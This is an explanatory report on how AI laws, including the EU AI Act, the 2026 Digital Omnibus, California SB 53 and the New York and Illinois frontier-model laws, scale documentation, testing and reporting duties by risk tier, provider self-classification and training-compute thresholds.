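# How documentation, testing and reporting duties for AI developers are scaled by risk, and whether proportionality weakens them

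## What the duties are and what it means to scale them

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly require companies that build AI systems to keep records about them, test them for dangers and tell public authorities when something goes wrong. Few of these laws impose the same duties on everyone. A firm that trains one of the world's most capable models has much more to do than a firm that sells a spam filter. Even two firms under identical rules may do different amounts of work, because the rules often don't specify how much is required. This approach, in which duties grow with the danger of the product and sometimes with the size of the company, is usually called risk-based regulation. Its defenders think it directs effort to where harm is most likely, while its critics suspect it lets companies decide how closely they are examined.

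The European Union has the most extensive example, the AI Act of 2024, along with a voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. The United States has no comprehensive federal counterpart (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, November 2026), but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, defined as general models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that builds a model or system and places it on the market is a "provider" in EU law and a "developer" in the American statutes.

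### Write it down, test it, report it

Documentation is the simplest of the duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a company that releases a new frontier model in the state to publish a transparency report on its website (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must include the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it.

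Testing means running model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate the risks those models pose. One such risk is that a criminal could use a model to find unknown security flaws in widely used open-source software. To test for this, the provider gives the model such software in a closed environment and records whether it finds and exploits the flaws. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three published tests of this kind.

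Reporting means giving information to a public body, often in confidence. If a frontier developer in California loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident.

The duties build on one another. SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, in each transparency report. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

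Regulators depend on these duties because developers hold nearly all the information. A member of the public who uses a chatbot sees only its answers, while the training data, internal test results and earlier versions sit on the company's servers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, including how companies acquire data, how they secure and test models before release, and how released models affect people. The problem is sharpest for models that a company uses internally before anyone outside has access to them. SB 53 therefore also requires the largest developers to give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

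Frontier developers also have more expertise than regulators. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observed in *Trust but Verify* that these companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, which is why SB 53 leaves them to design their own risk management. Governments do have other sources of information. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on someone else's model, and an expert panel of 60 supports its work. But employees and customers each have only some of the relevant information, and outside experts need evidence to examine. So a law that reduces a developer's testing or documentation duties usually also reduces what the regulator can know.

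### The laws and codes in view

Five instruments matter most for developers of advanced models. The table gives their position at the start of December 2026.

| Law or code | Place | Type | Date in force | Supervising body | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Binding | August 2024, with duties applying in stages; general-purpose models since August 2025 | AI Office for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for AI systems | AI Office enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
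| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | Voluntary | July 2025 (publication) | AI Office | In use as a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| SB 53 | California | Binding | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York | Binding | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Final text since March 2026; not yet in force |
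| SB 315 | Illinois | Binding | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Law since July 2026; not yet in force |

"In force" is a loose description of the AI Act. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began a year before the AI Office could enforce them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued when that power arrived, lists what the authorities would now enforce: the rules for general-purpose models, the bans on certain practices, and new requirements such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The list does not include the duties on high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for listed sensitive purposes or safety parts of regulated products. The notice also mentions more than 180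 signatories, but they signed a separate code of practice on labelling AI-generated content.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from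 January 2027, but need no safety framework or audit under the Illinois law until January 2028.

Congress may yet override some of these duties. A section of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), drawing on *Politico*'s coverage, reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it in November so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not signed on.

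South Korea also has a general AI statute in force, the AI Basic Act. Amendments on public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups took effect in July 2026, six months after the Act itself, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) in the newspaper Edaily.

### Two ways of scaling a duty

A legislature can scale duties by sorting companies, models or uses into tiers, each with its own obligations. SB 53 has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, those with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and address severe risks, and send the state the summaries on internal use. The AI Act similarly divides general-purpose models into tiers. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright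 policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those whose models carry systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk.

The other method works inside a tier. The law gives every company in the tier the same duty, but uses a word such as "appropriate", "reasonable" or "proportionate" to let the amount of work vary. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It must send its summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The framework must describe how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, but the statute does not set those thresholds. Two companies in California's top tier could therefore comply with very different frameworks. The EU's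 AI Act similarly requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

These methods differ in who makes the judgement. With a tier, the legislature decides in advance, and disputes are mostly about facts such as revenue. California's lawmakers evidently wanted to keep it that way. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. With an open-ended word, the developer decides first, case by case, and a regulator with enough information may disagree later.

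The open wording has a practical justification and is not simply a concession to industry. A statute that listed the exact tests for a dangerous model would age badly, because models soon master the previous year's tests, and a test that every new model passes reveals little about any of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, makes the related point that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". The drawback is that a company in the heaviest tier can still owe rather little if its duties are loosely worded and nobody checks how the company interprets them.

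### Proportionality as a legal test and as a figure of speech

In EU law, proportionality is a binding principle with a fixed structure. Mougan and colleagues, whose first two authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, set out its three parts:

- A measure is *suitable* if it pursues a legitimate aim consistently and systematically, and achieves at least a minimum of effect.
- It is *necessary* if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective.
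- It is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Suppose the Commission ordered every provider to hand over its complete training data, so that officials could look for breaches of copyright. The order would probably be suitable, since the data would show what the company had used. A published summary would be far less intrusive, but its availability would not make the order fail the necessity test, because a summary reveals less and so is not equally effective. An inspection on the provider's premises, with the same access to the data, would be a better candidate. If no such alternative existed, the remaining question would be whether the gain for copyright holders could justify the expense and the exposure of trade secrets. Much of the real dispute tends to be about this balance, which is the part of the test that depends most on judgement. Courts leave regulators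 some discretion when the answer depends on complex technical evidence that a judge is no better placed to assess.

The proportionality principle binds public authorities. It limits what the AI Office may demand of a provider, and in theory it also rules out measures too weak to serve their purpose, since those fail the suitability test. But companies have much more reason to challenge excessive measures in court than weak ones, so courts are likely to apply the principle more often against excess. EU law also has a binding precautionary principle, which acts as a counterweight by supporting action against serious harm before the science is certain. Mougan and colleagues invoke it to justify continuing to test a model until confidence in the risk estimate is adequate.

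This legal principle restrains the regulator, whereas the word "proportionate" in a company's duty sets how much the company must do and gives it an argument for doing less.

American usage is looser than either. The opening findings of SB 53 express the hope that developers will take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The sections that create the duties repeat neither phrase and set no test for proportionality. Elsewhere, critics have used the idea to object to a bill's scope. Newsom vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and "not appropriately risk based". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency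 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records Hochul's objection that the first RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Both complaints are about where to draw the line, and lawmakers settled them by negotiation. Neither requires anyone to show that a lighter rule would work equally well.

### Where the approach came from

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft borrowed from product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a lift or a toy is safe before selling it. It ranked AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, such as those that sift job applications, carried heavy documentation and testing duties. Chatbots had to disclose that they were machines, and most other software faced no new duties.

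The scheme relied on each system having a particular purpose. A general-purpose model may write a poem, rank job applicants or help with a cyberattack, depending on the user, so it has no obvious place in a ranking of uses. The EU's member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the text in December 2022, and the European Parliament added its own in June 2023, after ChatGPT made such models famous. The final Act of June 2024 keeps the tiers for uses and adds a separate set for models.

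California started with the most capable models. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to propose a way forward. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill and offered principles under the motto "trust but verify". Under these principles, policy should draw on companies' expertise and also create independent ways to check their claims, including whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to be ready to change the metric as well as the cutoff.

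SB 53 followed within four months. Its finding on balancing the technology's benefits against material risks repeats the report's first principle almost word for word. The statute fully adopts the "trust" part of the motto, since companies write their own frameworks, and partly adopts the "verify" part, through incident reports and whistleblower protection. Large developers must describe their approach to outside evaluation and disclose how far third parties were involved.

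New York and Illinois then copied much of the Californian text, including the thresholds. Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a "de facto national compliance standard" in the three laws, but Wiley Rein had already called New York's version another unique state standard, partly because it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California allows 15 days. The definitions match closely, but the duties differ more. Illinois has gone furthest on verification by requiring annual independent audits.

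The most detailed defence of the Californian approach comes from people who helped to design it. Singer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 report, argue that early regulation could entrench bad rules, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems by first making companies produce evidence. More than a year after the law passed, they still say California must choose, among other things, which companies to cover and how detailed a safety framework should be.

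## Tiers set by use, where the provider classifies its own system

The AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, but each provider decides whether its own product is on the list. A provider may also decide that a listed product is harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk tier. Most products go on sale without any authority having approved either decision.

### Two routes into the tier

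Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by existing EU safety legislation, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. That legislation must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation (a "notified body") checks the product against the rules. Software that looks for tumours in X-ray images is therefore high-risk if it needs a notified body's certificate as a medical device.

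Article 6(2) instead classifies a system by its intended use. It refers to Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The employment uses include targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

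Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises its system as a way to find the best ten applicants will struggle to argue that the system only files applications. But a vendor can sell a general office assistant without mentioning hiring. If an employer adapts that assistant to rank applicants, Article 25 may treat the employer as the provider, with all the provider's duties.

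### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The Commission's 2021 draft made every Annex III system high-risk. The final Act added an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
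- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A program that shows a teacher where her marking departed from her usual pattern would be an example.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas, such as translating the documents.

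An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability.

Suppose a vendor sells software that compares CVs with a job description and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the applicants in order of score and chooses whom to interview. Annex III names the filtering of job applications, so the software starts out as high-risk. The vendor argues that the software only prepares a decision that a person makes.

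That reply is weak on the facts. A recruiter with 400 applications and time to read 40 will never open the lowest-ranked ones, so the ranking has in effect rejected them. But an authority would not need to prove how far the recruiter relies on the ranking, because the exemption does not cover profiling. A suitability score is profiling, since it evaluates personal data to predict performance at work.

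Software that only copies names, degrees and previous jobs from CVs in different formats into one table evaluates nobody, so the vendor has a good case for calling the task narrow and procedural. A language model that writes a five-line summary of each CV without scoring anyone is harder to classify. The vendor can call this preparation, but a summary that leads with a famous employer or a two-year gap will influence the recruiter, and deciding what to mention arguably involves evaluating the person. Careful lawyers could disagree about the classification, but the vendor makes the first decision.

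Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) on 19 May. The draft is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, predicts that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, will still start from the Commission's interpretation. A provider that departs from it would then need to document its reasons. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

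### The record that an exempted provider owes

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system and show it to national authorities on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database, which is public except for entries on systems in areas such as policing and migration.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration but removed two items from the form in Annex VIII, section B. These were a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk (point 7) and the list of member states where the provider had made the system available (point 9). The provider must still describe the system's purpose and name the condition it relies on, so a reader can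 learn that a provider claims the "preparatory task" condition but not why. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the change does not undermine protection. That is probably true for an authority that asks for the full assessment, but less so for a journalist or a rejected applicant, who has no right to ask for it.

The loss may matter for authorities too. Article 80 allows a market surveillance authority to re-examine a system that a provider has classified as not high-risk, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Act directs authorities to the database in particular when they choose what to check, so a database of one-line claims gives them less information for finding doubtful cases.

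### What the label costs a provider

The exemption is valuable because of the work it avoids. The main duties for a provider in the tier are as follows:

- *Risk management.* The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, tests the system and repeats the process throughout its life. The vendor of the ranking software would have to consider whether it scores women or older applicants lower, and test for that before selling it.
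- *Technical documentation.* Annex IV sets the contents. They include the system's purpose and versions, its design choices, where the training data came from, how the provider tested it and with what results, the measures for human oversight, and later changes. Test reports must carry a date and the signature of the person responsible. The provider keeps the file for ten years after the system goes on the market.
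- *Logging.* The system must automatically record events as it runs, so that someone can later trace what happened. The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- *Conformity assessment.* The provider shows that the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product complies with its rules.

There are further requirements on data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

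For seven of the eight Annex III areas, providers assess the conformity of their own systems. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its documentation and confirms that both match how it built the product, with no outsider involved. The exception is biometric systems, though a provider that fully applies official technical standards may choose self-assessment there too. Annex I products follow their own safety laws, which often involve a notified body. The Omnibus clarified that adding AI to such a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use one. A manufacturer that product law allows to assess itself by following standards may still do so if it also applies standards that cover the AI requirements.

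So the vendor of the CV ranking software may decide, without an outside check, whether its software is in the tier and, if it is, whether the vendor has met the duties. A mistake about the tier is potentially worse for the public, because there may be no test report or log to examine afterwards.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have begun. The main changes to the tier are these:

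| Matter | AI Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for Annex I products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms | Also small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises | All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises |
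| Register entry for exempted systems | Includes grounds and countries | Omits both |

The EU defines a small mid-cap as a firm that is too large to count as small or medium-sized but has fewer than 750 employees and no more than 150 million euros in yearly turnover (or 129 million in assets). The simplified form must still cover the elements of Annex IV, and notified bodies must accept it. Another amended provision makes quality management proportionate to the provider's size but still requires the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance. In principle, then, a small firm writes less but has to meet the same standard. How much less will depend on the form, which the Commission has to design.

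The delay probably matters more than the forms. The Omnibus attributes it to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It also postpones Article 6, apart from the Commission's duty to issue guidelines, so providers need not yet record why they consider a system exempt. The Omnibus also clarifies how the Act treats systems already on the market. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its CV ranking software in November 2027, it may keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that retrains its software every few months might not benefit for long, but it will be the first to judge whether a change is significant.

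The Digital Omnibus replaced companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, which had applied since February 2025, with a weaker duty to take measures that support such understanding. One independent summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is therefore too generous in reporting that nothing already in force was rolled back. The Omnibus did add obligations elsewhere, including a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

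### Self-classification in New York City

The EU tier has no enforcement record yet, but New York City has tried something similar for hiring software. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision, according to the vendor guide *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026). The employer judges whether it does, a question close to the one in Article 6(3) about whether a system materially influences a decision.

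In the law's first year, Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required publications. Their paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no such tool, and others may have concluded that their tool gave recruiters only minor help. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that broke the law, which is what the paper's title refers to.

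Nearly all the audits that did appear reported impact ratios above 0.8, which is reassuring but perhaps suspicious. An impact ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group, so if it passes 20 percent of women and 25 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that employer discretion may explain the pattern, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. Auditors had discretion too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, notes that the city's rules let them decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An audit could also leave out certain historical data if it disclosed the choice.

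The study describes the law's early months, and a later audit of the city's enforcement partly fills the gap it left. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's complaint handling and compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones. These counts come second-hand from a compliance website, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*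 (2026).

The 17 instances were possible violations, not proven ones, and 32 companies are too few to give a rate for the city. The instances do show that much of the silence could have been investigated. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The agency has accepted most of the recommendations, so the finding may not describe its later work.

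The EU design is better in one respect. An EU provider that uses Article 6(3) must register and keep a record of its reasons, whereas a New York employer that considers itself outside the law leaves no record of that decision. But this helps only with providers that admit their product falls within Annex III. A vendor that describes its software as a general document assistant registers nothing, and an authority would have to find it through complaints or its own searches, as the New York agency must.

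### Uncertainty and burden among companies

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reports the companies' side of this. The researchers held 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people from companies of different sizes and from civil society, and coded the interview transcripts for recurring themes. A sample like this can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have tilted the sample towards firms with complaints. Because no high-risk duty applied yet, the interviewees mostly described what they expected to happen.

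Companies generally liked the idea of sorting systems by risk but found it hard to apply. A regulatory specialist described the basic question as "Are we prohibited, high risk or are we low risk?" and said that the answer affects a product's resources, development time and sales cycle. Some companies avoided high-risk systems, even when this hurt their business. Others changed how they described their products to look less exposed to regulation, which matters for Article 6 because the provider's own description helps determine the tier. One civil society representative said that the boundary for systems used in the courts sounded like "a loophole to opt out".

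The evidence on burden is mixed. An employee of the forklift maker Jungheinrich said the company would have to produce 20 or 50 documents and keep them up to date. The bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with what German banking supervision already requires. If so, much of the paperwork would be repetition. The head of research at the hiring-software company Empion, the interviewee closest to the CV example, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said her firm had always documented its work. But she also said that compliance was virtually impossible for smaller companies, partly because the Act is about a thousand pages long (the published Act has 144).

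### Fixed lists misclassify too

Taking the judgement away from providers and relying on the list alone would also cause problems. Under the 2021 draft, a program that only spots duplicate job applications would have carried the same duties as one that ranks the applicants. Several of the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed argued that risk depends on the context of use, which no list written in advance can fully describe. A list also misses harmful uses that its drafters did not foresee, and the Commission can add them only through a formal procedure.

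Article 6(1), a fixed rule with no exemption like the one in Article 6(3), illustrates the problem. As written in 2024, it could classify an AI component as high-risk if the product containing it needed third-party assessment for any reason, including radio interference. Lawmakers had to correct the rule before it had applied to any product. The Omnibus now excludes products that need the assessment solely for reasons other than health and safety. It also excludes components that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone.

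Hacker and colleagues would go further and move hiring, credit scoring and insurance out of Annex III into laws for those sectors. They think a dedicated directive on AI at work would fit better with labour law, and they don't claim that hiring software is safe. Some interviewees wanted more categories between limited and high risk. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, objected that extra categories would add complexity and legal uncertainty. Each new boundary would also give providers another classification to dispute.

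The European Parliament had proposed a different compromise in June 2023. A provider that considered its Annex III system harmless would send a reasoned notice to the national authority, which would have three months to object. This would have kept the flexibility of the exemption while giving an official the provider's reasons before the sale. It would also have required authorities with enough staff to read the notices, and three years later many member states had still not set up their authorities.

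## Tiers set by training compute and company revenue

General-purpose models do not fit a list of uses, so the EU and the three American states sort them mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The states also consider the company's revenue. The laws express compute in powers of ten, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros and 10^26 is ten times as much.

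### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Threshold | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations, for a model that generates language, images or video | EU | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose, so the provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| More than 10^25 operations | EU | The Act presumes systemic risk, so the provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk |
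| More than 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | The model is a frontier model, and its developer owes the basic duties |
| A frontier model and more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue | California, New York, Illinois | The company is a large frontier developer and owes the heavier duties, such as a safety framework |

The figure of 10^23 operations comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers but explain how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. The Act itself does not include the figure and defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks. The Commission started from a recital in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It then looked at eight models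 of roughly that size, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. One with 3.8 billion parameters fell below 10^23, while one with 600 million parameters was above it because its developer had used about eleven times as much training data.

The Commission uses 10^23 training operations as a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if it took 10^24 operations to train, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can.

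The Act itself contains the 10^25 threshold, but only as a presumption. The legal criterion for the systemic-risk tier is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats training compute above the threshold as evidence of them.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Maldonado's article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. No model on the market had passed that threshold at the time, and Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for the number. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required that the training compute cost at least 100 million dollars, and it covered models derived from larger ones. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's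 wording. Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in the House also use the 10^26 threshold.

The revenue threshold applies to the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation therefore counts as a large frontier developer.

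### Counting the operations

The Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation for large language models of the usual design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct it takes about four more.

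Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63 percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The company then trains the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving mathematics and programming problems. If this takes another 4 × 10^24 operations, the total becomes 1.03 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk.

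The company would probably calculate the compute used in the later training from its chip use. The guidelines' second formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and reaches 50 percent of it. At that rate, 2,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^24 operations in about 47 days.

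Providers must count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are public. It need not count safety tests, which is sensible, because otherwise more testing could push a company into a heavier tier. It also leaves out failed experiments and, if it trained the model on a larger model's outputs (distillation), the compute used to train the larger model.

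A provider may use any method that it believes to be accurate within 30 percent of its estimate, if it documents its assumptions. If a provider honestly estimates 8 × 10^24, the true figure could therefore be 1.04 × 10^25. This matters little for most models because the thresholds are ten or a hundred times apart, but it gives a provider near a threshold some room to choose its tier.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

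Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate total compute before the main training run starts, because they reserve chips long in advance. The company in the example would have to notify before training began if it had already planned the reinforcement learning. If it added that stage later, it would have to notify once it knew the total would exceed 10^25. The notification states the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company reached it.

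The provider may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and the Commission assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

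The Commission's standard of "the most advanced models" shifts as models improve, so a rebuttal should become easier for a model as others overtake it. The 70-billion-parameter model would have a reasonable case if the leading models had used twenty times as much compute and performed much better. But the provider cannot base its rebuttal on safeguards. If a model could help someone build a weapon but has a filter that blocks such requests, the Commission still considers the risk present, because the duties exist partly to check that the filter keeps working.

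The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute among the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. A European Commission question-and-answer page also lists capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. The extra duties apply to a designated provider as soon as the Commission informs it, and the provider may ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

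Article 51 makes ability the criterion for the tier, so a model whose abilities match the best belongs in it regardless of compute. But a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model's training passes 10^25 operations or if it heavily modifies a model already in the tier. A company with a very capable model trained on less compute may therefore owe the systemic-risk duties without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. The Commission could close this gap with a delegated act (a measure that amends or supplements details of a law) setting out how to measure ability. In February 2026, however, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority for the year.

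### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies start from a model that another firm trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its ordinary documentation duties then cover only the modification, for example the new training data. If the original carries systemic risk, so does the modified model, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission says that most fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model) will fall below this threshold.

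The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. By the formula above, training on one trillion extra tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 × 10^23 for one with 70 billion. A fixed compute threshold would treat the two modifiers differently even though they added the same amount of data.

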